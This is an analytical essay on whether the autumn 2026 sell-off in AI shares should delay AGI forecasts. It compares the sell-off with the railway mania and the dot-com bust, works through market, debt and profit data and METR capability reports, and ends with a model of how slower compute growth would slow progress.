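The British railway mania was one of the largest technology booms in history. The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, while the network more than doubled in length (Odlyzko 2012, *The Railway Mania*). The table also shows the number of miles Parliament authorised each year, from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

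| Year | Share index | Miles in service | Miles authorised that year | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | | 2,240 | 805 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 167.9 (summer) | 2,536 | 2,700 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | | 3,142 | 4,538 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | | 3,945 | 1,354 | £2,870 |
| 1849 | 60.5 (end of year) | 5,996 | | £2,100 |
| 1850 | | 6,621 | 8 | £2,080 |

Total railway revenue, calculated as miles times revenue per mile, rose from about £8.8m in 1845 to £13.8m in 1850. Customers were spending over 50% more on railways, but the companies had built track much faster than demand grew.

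Investment peaked in 1847, at about £44m, two years after share prices. Companies needed a year or more to begin construction after Parliament approved a line, and once they had spent heavily, they preferred finishing it for a small return to abandoning it. Even in 1850, they invested more than in any year before 1845. Investment nearly stopped in the early 1850s. The next railway mania, in the 1860s, was about as large in real capital investment, according to Odlyzko, so the slump seems to have lasted roughly a decade.

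An earlier boom in British railway shares collapsed in 1837, but lines begun during it became profitable within a few years, and people came to think that investors had given up too soon. The boom of the 1840s, however, left Britain with too many lines. Odlyzko (2016) reports Mark Casson's estimate that the network of 1914, about 20,000 miles long, had 50 per cent more track than necessary.

### The internet after 2000

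The Nasdaq Composite lost 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, but internet use kept growing. The number of users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005, and American internet traffic roughly doubled each year in the early 2000s.

Investment in telecoms networks did not recover so easily. Around the turn of the century, companies spent roughly $100bn on long-distance fibre-optic cable in the United States, and European mobile operators spent about as much on licences for 3G, the first networks designed for mobile internet. Several large telecoms companies then went bankrupt, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. Investment by American telecoms companies had roughly halved by 2003, and twenty years later it had still not returned to its peak in dollar terms.

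Traffic could keep growing because the cable was already in the ground and had plenty of spare capacity. British railways also added most of their new miles with money that investors had committed before prices collapsed. A network's growth in the first years after a crash is therefore weak evidence of whether the crash slowed the technology down. The crash's effect is easier to see in the projects that companies never began, such as the railway lines they were no longer asking Parliament to authorise in 1850.

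### When falling prices accompanied a failure

Some railway companies deserved their low share prices. The promoters of the lines that became the East Anglian Railway told Parliament that construction would cost £8,786 a mile and that each mile would bring in £1,070 a year. Construction actually cost £18,342 a mile, and in 1855 each mile brought in £687. Yearly revenue was therefore 4 per cent of the construction cost instead of the promised 12, before paying for coal or staff. Other new lines also cost more and earned less than investors had expected. The trains worked, so the failure was commercial rather than technical. A forecaster could have correctly concluded from the crash that railways would be less profitable than promised, but not that people would stop using them.

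Fuel-cell cars are closer to a technology that failed. The Canadian company Ballard Power Systems was developing the cells, and its partner DaimlerChrysler planned to have cars on sale by 2004. Ballard's shares lost more than 90% of their value after March 2000, and fuel-cell cars are still rare. Anyone who took the crash as a sign that the cars would be late was right. But internet companies' shares fell at the same time, and the internet spread quickly. A forecaster could not have known from share prices alone which technology would succeed.

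### What the successes leave out

One success, such as the internet's after the dot-com crash, cannot show how much a crash should change a forecast. Commentators often cite the internet to argue that we would learn little about AI from a crash in AI shares. A column in The National in November 2026, for example, correctly points out that the dot-com crash wiped out trillions of dollars and the internet still transformed almost every industry.

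The likelihood ratio also depends on how often shares crash when a technology fails. Suppose 100 technologies go through a boom, and 30 of them succeed. Shares crash in 15 of the successes and in 63 of the 70 failures. Of the 78 technologies with a crash, 15 succeeded, or 19 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of all the technologies. A historian who studied only the successes would miss this difference. He or she would find that half of them had a crash, and might conclude that crashes mean little. These numbers are invented, because nobody in this literature has counted the failures.

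Historical samples tend to leave out technologies that failed. Greenwood and colleagues used an industry classification published in 1997, which has a category for aircraft but none for airships. Sorescu and colleagues chose innovations that turned out to be important. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge the same bias in their theory. Investors in their model never expect prices to fall, and the boom and crash appear only in hindsight, among technologies that the economy adopted.

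Railways and the internet also differ from AGI in that they already worked when their shares crashed. Passengers had been travelling by steam train for years by 1845, and people were shopping online in 2000. Engineers kept improving both, but neither needed a research breakthrough to become useful. Companies had to expand them and find more customers. Nobody has built AGI yet or knows whether today's methods will be enough. A crash in railway shares could mean only that investors had overestimated demand, but a crash in AI shares could also mean that research was going badly.

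Biotechnology is a closer comparison, because many of its companies were still trying to develop their first drugs. The economist Burton Malkiel, quoted by Pástor and Veronesi, wrote that most biotechnology shares lost three-quarters of their value between the mid- and late 1980s. Researchers carried on and eventually produced many important medicines, so a crash need not end a technology that still depends on discoveries. But people remember this field, too, because it succeeded.

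Eventual success is also a poor test for a timeline, which depends on when a technology arrives. European mobile operators were right in 2000 that people would want the internet on their phones, but most of their customers did not use it much until smartphones became popular years later. Mobile internet survived a crash, but a forecast that it would be in wide use by 2003 would have been years too early. Anyone using past crashes to estimate the chance of AGI by 2030 should therefore count technologies that arrived late separately from those that arrived on time.

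## What did the AI sell-off of autumn 2026 show?

Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 both reached records on 6 October 2026. Six and a half weeks later, Nvidia had lost almost half its value. AI shares then recovered part of their losses, but fell again on 4 December. Commentators have blamed interest rates, debt, voters, a scandal at Nvidia and doubts about AI's profits. A forecaster can check several of these explanations against the bond yields, company results and AI test results published while prices fell.

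### From the October record to December

The decline was slow at first. On 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite closed about 7 per cent below its record. The next day it fell 5.5 per cent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 6.4 per cent and lost roughly $2.3tn in value. Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent, its rival AMD 17.3 per cent, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI companies, 9.8 per cent. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2 and 4 per cent each.

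Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned in November over an affair that led Congress to ask whether he had put national security at risk. On 17 November the company reported excellent results, and two days later Anthropic's shares began trading. Neither event steadied investors for long. On 20 November, Nvidia fell 14 per cent, the Nasdaq Composite 5.3 per cent and Anthropic 8.5 per cent, to $88.91. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, adds that Reuters reported the same day that the US markets regulator was investigating Nvidia's accounting. The falls left Nvidia 47.5 per cent below its record high, the Composite 17.9 per cent below its own and the S&P 500 11.6 per cent below its own.

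Nvidia's shares soared after its board reinstated Huang on 23 November, but two days later the Nasdaq-100 fell as low as 24,910, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). That was more than 20 per cent below its record of about 31,361, and so a bear market by the usual convention. The index recovered to close at 26,047, which was 17 per cent below the record. Anthropic's shares had dropped below their offer price of $83 on 24 November, and The Irish Times reports that they fell to just under $75 the next day.

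Stocks then rebounded. The Nasdaq-100 closed at 27,523.77 on 1 December, 12 per cent below its record, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026). Anthropic was back at $110.76 and the S&P 500 was within 5.3 per cent of its record, according to Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. Three days later, investors heard that Nvidia might delay a quarterly filing, and they also worried about OpenAI's revenue targets. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.36 per cent and the S&P 500 1.47 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

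Whether this was an AI market crash depends on which companies you count. By late November, the US chip index was 40.1 per cent below its 2026 peak, and South Korea's Kospi, which two memory-chip makers dominate, was down 48.5 per cent. Both falls are far past the 20 per cent threshold. The Nasdaq-100 only just reached it, and the S&P 500 never came close. Investors turned against companies that make or rent out AI hardware much more than against those that buy it.

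### Profits rose while prices fell

Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8bn, and beaten the company's guidance by a record $7.8bn. In a note of 27 November, the Indian broker JM Financial listed similar results at other companies and concluded that "this is not an earnings sell-off" (NDTV Profit, 2026). Revenue grew 41 per cent at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, and 328 per cent at SK Hynix, which makes memory. Analysts raised their forecasts of TSMC's 2027 earnings by 7 per cent in a month, even as they cut the share prices they expected.

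The price–earnings ratio is the share price divided by the profit per share, so it falls when the price falls and profit forecasts hold up. Several published figures for this ratio seem to conflict.

| Date | Source | Companies | Price divided by expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fall of 20 November | The Economist | Nvidia | under 9 |
| After the fall of 20 November | The Economist | American chipmakers | 10 |
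| After the fall of 20 November | The Economist | Nasdaq | under 20 |
| 27 November | JM Financial, in NDTV Profit | Nvidia | about 13 |
| 1 December | The Business Times | S&P 500 | about 17 |

The Nasdaq and S&P 500 figures don't conflict, because they describe different sets of companies. The two Nvidia figures do conflict, and the rebound explains only part of the gap. If a ratio of 9 was right when the shares were 47.5 per cent below their record, it would have been about 11 on 1 December, when they were 34 per cent below. The rest of the gap probably comes from using earnings for different periods. *The Economist* (republished in Hindustan Times as *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?*) describes its Nasdaq ratio as based on earnings over the next 12 months. For a company growing as fast as Nvidia, using a financial year that was already partly over would give much lower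 earnings and therefore a higher ratio.

Much of the fall in chipmakers' ratio of price to expected earnings also came before the crash. Just over a year earlier, investors had paid nearly 35 times expected earnings for these companies. Chip shares fell by roughly 43 per cent from their peak, which implies a ratio of about 18 at the peak if forecasts stayed the same during the fall. The ratio had halved while prices were rising because analysts were raising their profit forecasts even faster. Investors seem to have doubted for some time that such profits would last.

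A price-to-earnings ratio of 9 implies a lot of doubt. Suppose Nvidia paid out all its profits and investors required a return of 10 per cent a year. The formula P = D/(r − g) then implies that its profits would shrink by about 1 per cent a year for ever. At the October record, the same calculation gives growth of about 4 per cent. Alternatively, investors may have kept the 4 per cent growth forecast and raised the return they required from 10 to about 15 per cent. Analysts can raise their forecasts for 2027 while investors lose confidence in its profits in 2035, so JM Financial's conclusion covers only the next year or two.

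### Interest rates and fear

Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG called Huang's return "a sideshow" in The Irish Times and blamed higher interest rates, which make it harder for AI companies to keep borrowing. Inflation had reached 3.8 per cent, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate again on 10 December. The yield on ten-year US government bonds closed at 5.053 per cent on 1 December, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026).

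Yet yields moved little during the worst of the sell-off. The ten-year yield was 4.90 per cent on 4 November and 5.01 per cent on 4 December. If the required return on a share is 4 percentage points above its growth rate, raising that return by 0.11 points lowers the price by less than 3 per cent. Yields also tended to move in the same direction as AI shares, whereas they would have moved in the opposite direction if rates had been driving share prices. They fell with AI shares on 5 and 25 November, as yields do in an ordinary panic, and rose with them on 1 December. Rates may have hurt AI shares earlier in the year, and they made debts more expensive, but they cannot directly explain why chip shares lost two-fifths of their value.

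Fear explains more, at least on some days. The VIX, which measures the volatility investors expect in the S&P 500, rose more than 65 per cent on 5 November and was above 35 on the 25th, over twice its September low. Around 20 November, bitcoin and gold fell along with shares. Nervous investors usually buy gold, so its fall suggests some were selling whatever they could to raise cash. The Business Times lists forced selling among the causes but gives no figures for it.

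On 4 December, Nvidia's shares dropped 7.6 per cent during the day, as The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports. American employers had unexpectedly cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, bond yields fell, and most shares outside technology rose, including those of homebuilders and retailers. Lower rates and a calm market should both have helped Nvidia, so investors must have been reacting to something specific to AI companies rather than general fear.

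### Debt, voters and Nvidia

Many AI companies had come to depend on borrowed money. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank finding that free cash flow, the money left over after investment, had turned negative in 2026 at most of the largest American cloud companies. These companies can still borrow easily. On 1 December, Amazon said it was seeking another $13bn from investors, and its shares rose.

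Neoclouds, the smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, were weaker borrowers. Shares in one of them, CoreWeave, more than quadrupled after it went public in 2025 and then lost the entire gain. The economist Jared Bernstein quotes James Mackintosh of the *Wall Street Journal*, who calls neoclouds the "subprime borrowers of this cycle". In Bernstein's comparison of types of AI company, neoclouds and the makers of chips and hard drives had risen fastest and then fell furthest. Chip shares doubled before losing 43 per cent, which left them about 14 per cent above where they started. A forecaster who didn't shorten their AGI timeline when chip shares doubled has little reason to lengthen it now.

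Nvidia was also exposed to its customers' debts. According to JM Financial, it had guaranteed up to $105bn of OpenAI's data-centre leases. JM Financial saw the first sign of trouble in OpenAI's November funding round, which was smaller and priced lower than investors were used to. News about OpenAI's revenue therefore moved the whole sector. A report of its ambitious sales plans supported AI shares on 1 December, and worries about its targets helped push them down on 4 December.

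Credit trouble is partly connected to what AI can do. Although a lender's worries about interest rates are not evidence about AI, a lender who worries that OpenAI will miss its targets may doubt that customers will find its models useful enough, or may merely expect them to buy from Anthropic.

In the midterms, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. If the new rules slow construction, they could delay AGI. But the timing counts against the vote as an explanation for the fall of 5 November. Investors had already had a full trading day to react to the results, and on that day the Dow Jones index rose 3 per cent, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. They may have needed another day to notice the local measures, though this is speculation.

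Huang's scandal cannot have started the sell-off either. He admitted the affair only after the fall of 5 November, and AMD, which had no scandal, lost nearly twice as much as Nvidia that day. The scandal does help to explain why Nvidia fell 23 per cent in the week to 20 November while the Nasdaq fell 10 per cent. By then, investors had new reasons to distrust Nvidia's management, including the accounting investigation and the delayed filing. These problems could greatly reduce the value of Nvidia's shares without affecting the performance of its chips.

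### Who will make money from AI?

The Economist thought investors had begun to doubt that anyone would make much money from AI. It built on an observation by Torsten Slok of the investment company Apollo, made shortly before prices began to fall. Analysts expected the yearly operating cash flow of technology companies that sell AI to double between 2025 and 2028, to around $2.4tn, but analysts who follow the companies that buy AI expected only modest increases. The extra $1.2tn a year has to come from customers, few of whom seemed set to earn it back. Slok concluded that one group of analysts must be wrong.

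This explanation comes closest to bad news about AI's abilities, because customers will eventually stop paying for models that can't do enough useful work. But customers might also fail to get richer from AI that works very well. Suppose a company with sales of $100 and costs of $90 pays $4 for AI that saves it $10, so its profit rises from $10 to $16. If its competitors do the same, they may all cut their prices by $6, which brings the profit back to $10. The AI still saves the company $10, but an analyst looking at its cash flow would see no sign of it. The Economist raises a similar possibility and compares it to advertising, which companies buy because their rivals do. In that case the sellers of AI would still do well, and investors would have been wrong to sell.

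Some evidence suggests that AI is already raising profits for companies that use it. Morgan Stanley expected profit margins at companies it classifies as "AI adopters" to widen by 4.6 percentage points in 2026 and about another 1.5 points in 2027, more than in the S&P 500 as a whole. The 2027 figure and part of the 2026 figure are forecasts, and the difference may reflect good management if well-run companies adopt AI sooner. Still, these numbers would be surprising if customers had tried AI and found it useless.

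### What AI systems did in the same weeks

If AI progress had slowed or reversed, test results should have shown it. Several of the year's most surprising results came out on the same days as the largest market moves.

| Date | Markets | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Nvidia and the S&P 500 reach records | OpenAI announces a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq-100 falls 6.4 per cent | METR reports that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed |
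| 20 November | Nvidia falls 14 per cent | An Anthropic mathematician announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 1 December | Nvidia rises 2.8 per cent | Anthropic reports a theoretical attack on problems that encryption relies on |

The dates are probably a coincidence. Good AI news could in theory cause a crash by raising interest rates, but the ten-year yield fell on 5 November, and investors were buying government bonds around 20 November. On 1 December, Anthropic's own shares fell more than 4 per cent after the encryption announcement but finished the day 4 per cent higher.

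METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test results, they improved 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of it to researchers' use of AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain.

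Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

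The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof he had written with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1m prize from an American institute. OpenAI had claimed to have solved another in September, and superforecasters then gave a 10 per cent chance that any more would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

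Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes his admission that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had meanwhile drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which others are still checking. If the proof holds up, at least one person was able to solve the problem unaided. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because software can check each step and give the model feedback on its mistakes.

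On the same day, METR published further results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete about half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weak at tasks needing judgment. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. This changed the doubling time of the horizons by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be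 wrong by a factor of more than two.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do at work, comparing them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October, the length of real OpenAI research tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than the METR trend predicted. This fits METR's finding about judgment. It also suggests how the Riemann proof and Slok's worry could both be right, since most companies need help with messy work that no computer can mark.

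Naam's data concern a gap between tests and real work that existed before October. They don't show that AI got worse or stopped improving in the autumn. Developers also kept releasing models. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that early users had been remarkably positive about Google's Gemini Neon.

### Forecasts that moved during the sell-off

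Some prominent forecasters brought their dates forward while AI shares were falling. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's new estimates for the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the group's forecasters now expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median had been around 2030, and Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which it equates with AGI, would arrive before 2028.

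METR's report was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's figure was 1.9, and attributing 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. The group then kept only the model's simulations that matched the new estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

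These forecasters already expected AGI early, and much of the change in their forecasts rests on one report whose best evidence is secret. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of that change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent. He also thought that people shocked by METR's findings should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own progress. The Metaculus forecasts from 26 October came before METR's report, so they cannot show whether a broader group of forecasters reacted the same way.

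AI shares kept falling even though investors could read METR's report. This doesn't necessarily mean that investors disagreed with the report about the technology, since someone could accept all of it and still not want to own a chipmaker whose largest customers rely on borrowed money.

### Which explanations survive

The evidence suggests that the sell-off most likely happened because investors lost confidence in how AI companies finance themselves and in how much they will earn in the more distant future. Both explanations fit the concentration of losses in chipmakers and neoclouds, as well as the fall of 4 December, which came even though bond yields and the wider market were moving in AI companies' favour. Nvidia's own troubles made its losses worse. High interest rates contributed mainly by making debt harder to service, and panic deepened the November falls. It is least likely that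 investors were suddenly disappointed with AI's abilities, since profits, test results and mathematical discoveries were all encouraging.

It remains unclear why investors lost confidence in distant profits. They may have expected competition to pass the gains from AI to customers, which would have little bearing on when AGI will arrive. Or they may have noticed, before most forecasters did, that businesses were getting less out of AI than its test results had led people to expect. Share prices and price–earnings ratios would fall in either case, so they don't show which explanation is right.

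The rebound doesn't show whether the recovery will last. Bernstein points out that American shares rallied several times after the dot-com bubble burst and were nearly back at their peak after 125 trading days, but then fell for two more years. In 1987, shares looked much worse at the same stage than they did in late November 2026, but they recovered fairly quickly.

Company figures should be more informative than market prices. The large cloud companies will give their first spending plans for 2027 when they report results in late January. Analysts expect the four largest to spend 28 per cent more than in 2026. If lenders are the problem, neoclouds should have to cut back while customers of every developer keep using more AI. If AI is less useful than investors had believed, those customers should start using less of it, even at lower prices.

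## How much would a fall in investment delay AGI?

A fall in share prices cannot slow AI research by itself. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value between 6 October and 20 November 2026, but its chips ran as fast as before. A crash delays AGI only through a series of steps, any of which can fail: raising money becomes more expensive for AI companies, they spend less as a result, the lower spending leaves them with less compute, and having less compute slows progress.

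### From share prices to the cost of money

A crash immediately affects companies that raise money by selling new shares. A company worth $100bn that needs $10bn has to sell new shares equal to a tenth of its value. If its share price halves, it has to sell shares equal to a fifth. OpenAI and many smaller developers raise money this way. The hyperscalers don't need to, because their older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, bring in so much cash.

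In 2026, that cash was no longer enough. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow had turned negative at most American hyperscalers and cited forecasts that the shortfall will last until 2028, according to Kommersant's *ЕЦБ предупредил об угрозе долгового пузыря на рынке искусственного интеллекта*. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that hyperscalers sold more than $200bn of bonds in the United States in 2026 to help fill the gap. The ECB warned that losses could now spread from shares to bonds if investors' mood changed (The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*). Lenders had already begun to charge hyperscalers more than other companies with the same credit rating, especially for long-term loans.

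Much of this debt will also outlast the chips it pays for. If a company buys chips with a ten-year bond and has to replace them after five years, it needs a second loan while it still owes the first. Some companies borrow from their suppliers instead. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. Supplier lending may shrink too. Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about supporting its customers, according to Croucher.

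Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports estimates by the rating agency Moody's that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave will invest about $800bn in 2026, and that they generated $644bn in cash after dividends in the year to June. Without borrowing, they would have to cut their spending by roughly a fifth. They would still spend more than the combined total for nine of the world's largest cloud companies in 2025, which was about $465bn by the figures in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

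The companies included in the total differ widely, and spare cash at Microsoft does not help Oracle. Moody's expects most hyperscalers to cope with more debt. A loss of confidence would mainly hurt smaller cloud companies and AI developers that rely on outside money, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). But the date of AGI depends on the fastest developer. If Google can fund its research from advertising, widespread bankruptcies among smaller cloud companies might delay AGI very little. The delay would be longer if the leading developer had no other business to support it.

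### From the cost of money to spending

Higher interest rates raise the yearly cost of chips only slightly, because chips become obsolete so quickly that most of that cost is repaying the principal. A company that borrows $100 for five years pays $23.70 a year at 6 per cent interest and $25.70 at 9 per cent, an increase of only 8 per cent. For a power station with a 20-year loan, the same change in rates adds 26 per cent. A big fall in spending is more likely to happen because lenders refuse to lend at all, or because managers stop believing that customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

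Even then, signed contracts would sustain some of the spending. In mid-2026, the five hyperscalers had $2.8tn of commitments that Moody's mostly leaves out of its measure of their debt, including about $1tn in data-centre leases that had not yet begun. The ECB counts more than $4tn (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The two institutions evidently define commitments differently, but even the smaller figure equals more than three years of spending at the 2026 rate. Some of these commitments may not be met, though, because a bankrupt neocloud stops building and a hyperscaler may pay to get out of a lease.

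Builders also raise much of the money years before a data centre opens. JPMorgan strategists quoted in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* think companies have already paid for much of the construction planned for 2027, so "funding in 2027 is really for 2028". If they are right, a credit freeze that began in December 2026 would mostly reduce the compute available from 2028.

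Forecasts of capital expenditure for 2027 show no fall. The table adds estimates by Goldman Sachs and the research firm Entext, both from Bloomberg; an October estimate by the research firm TrendForce; and Gartner's estimate from Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*.

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Five American hyperscalers and CoreWeave | $800bn | over $1tn | over 25% |
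| Entext | AI capital spending | | | about 25% |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers' spending on AI | $800bn (implied) | $1.2tn | 50% |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capital spending | | $1.4tn | nearly 100% |
| TrendForce | Nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese | $957bn | over $1.5tn | 60% |
| Gartner | AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.56tn | $2.4tn | 53% |

The dollar amounts differ partly because the forecasters count different companies and kinds of spending. TrendForce made its forecast before the November falls, but Moody's gave similar figures before and after the worst of them. On 12 November it expected hyperscalers to spend nearly $1tn, and on 30 November it expected them to spend more than $1tn, according to Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn*. However, the later figure includes CoreWeave and the earlier one may not.

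JPMorgan expects spending to level off in 2028 even without a crisis. Estimates of the delay from a crash should use that path as their baseline, rather than endless growth. On that baseline, a crash that only keeps spending flat in 2028 would cause no delay.

A later crash could do more damage. JPMorgan expects the industry to build $7tn of data centres from 2027 to 2031, with $2.9tn of equity coming largely from hyperscalers' own cash. Lenders would have to provide the remaining $4tn or so, more than half the total.

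A government could step in if lenders withdrew. Spending at Moody's six companies exceeds their cash flow by about $160bn, which is less than a fifth of annual US defence spending, and competition with China would give politicians a reason to cover the shortfall. But American voters recently backed local restrictions on data centres, so a rescue would probably be unpopular.

### From spending to compute

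The compute available in a given year depends on all the chips in operation, and that year's spending only adds to them. Suppose, for illustration, that spending on chips has doubled every year, a dollar buys 40 per cent more compute each year, and chips last five years. Installed compute then multiplies by 2.8 each year. If companies bought no chips next year, installed compute would fall by only 1 per cent. The table shows less extreme cases.

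| Spending on chips | Growth in installed compute, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 2.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Grows by 25 per cent a year | 2.1-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Stays flat | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |

If investment grew by 25 per cent, the lowest of the forecasts for 2027, installed compute would still double in the first year. Compute could grow more slowly than that, because a dollar may not buy 40 per cent more of it. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise by 81 per cent in 2027, but some of the increase will pay for more expensive memory rather than more chips. In a slump, prices would probably fall. If companies cut their spending by a third and chips became 20 per cent cheaper, they would buy only 17 per cent fewer chips.

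Construction may also be limited by memory and electricity rather than money. Key4biz reports that buyers have reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028, and that a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. If the industry has money for 150 data centres but electricity for only 100, it can lose a third of that money and still build 100.

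When a neocloud fails, its chips keep working. Its creditors will want to sell them or rent them out, and developers who still have cash can get compute cheaply. The industry loses only the chips the failed company would have bought later. How developers divide their compute may matter more. A developer short of money might use its chips to serve paying customers and run fewer experiments, so research could slow even while total compute was growing.

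### From compute to progress

To estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, which measures how much developers get out of each unit of compute. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

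Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If compute for experiments grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast as compute. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, so does the time horizon's, because developers have less compute for experiments as well as for training. If human researchers also contribute to efficiency and their number keeps growing, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

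They tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. A given percentage increase in compute should lengthen the time horizon by a fixed percentage, whatever the model's size or family. This fitted the data well, explaining 91 per cent of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95 per cent after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. But two families are not much evidence, and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

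Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI reaches 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the earlier trend had continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. For week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability, the delay is only two years, because AI makes more of the necessary progress before compute growth slows. If the gains from extra compute level off, that delay rises to seven years.

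These long delays don't require a crash, since OpenAI was already planning for slower growth. They also show how much the growth rate matters. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) starts from the 39-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o1 model and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, month-long tasks were eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, they would have been about seven months further off, whereas halving the growth rate would have added 4.8 years.

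The model's main weakness is that it leaves out the possibility of AI speeding up research without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model stops being accurate if that happens. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that it may already be happening, since progress there sped up without faster growth in compute, which the model rules out. The model's estimated delays may therefore be too long for a developer whose AI already does much of its research. Some delay would remain, because AIs doing research run on chips and need compute for their experiments.

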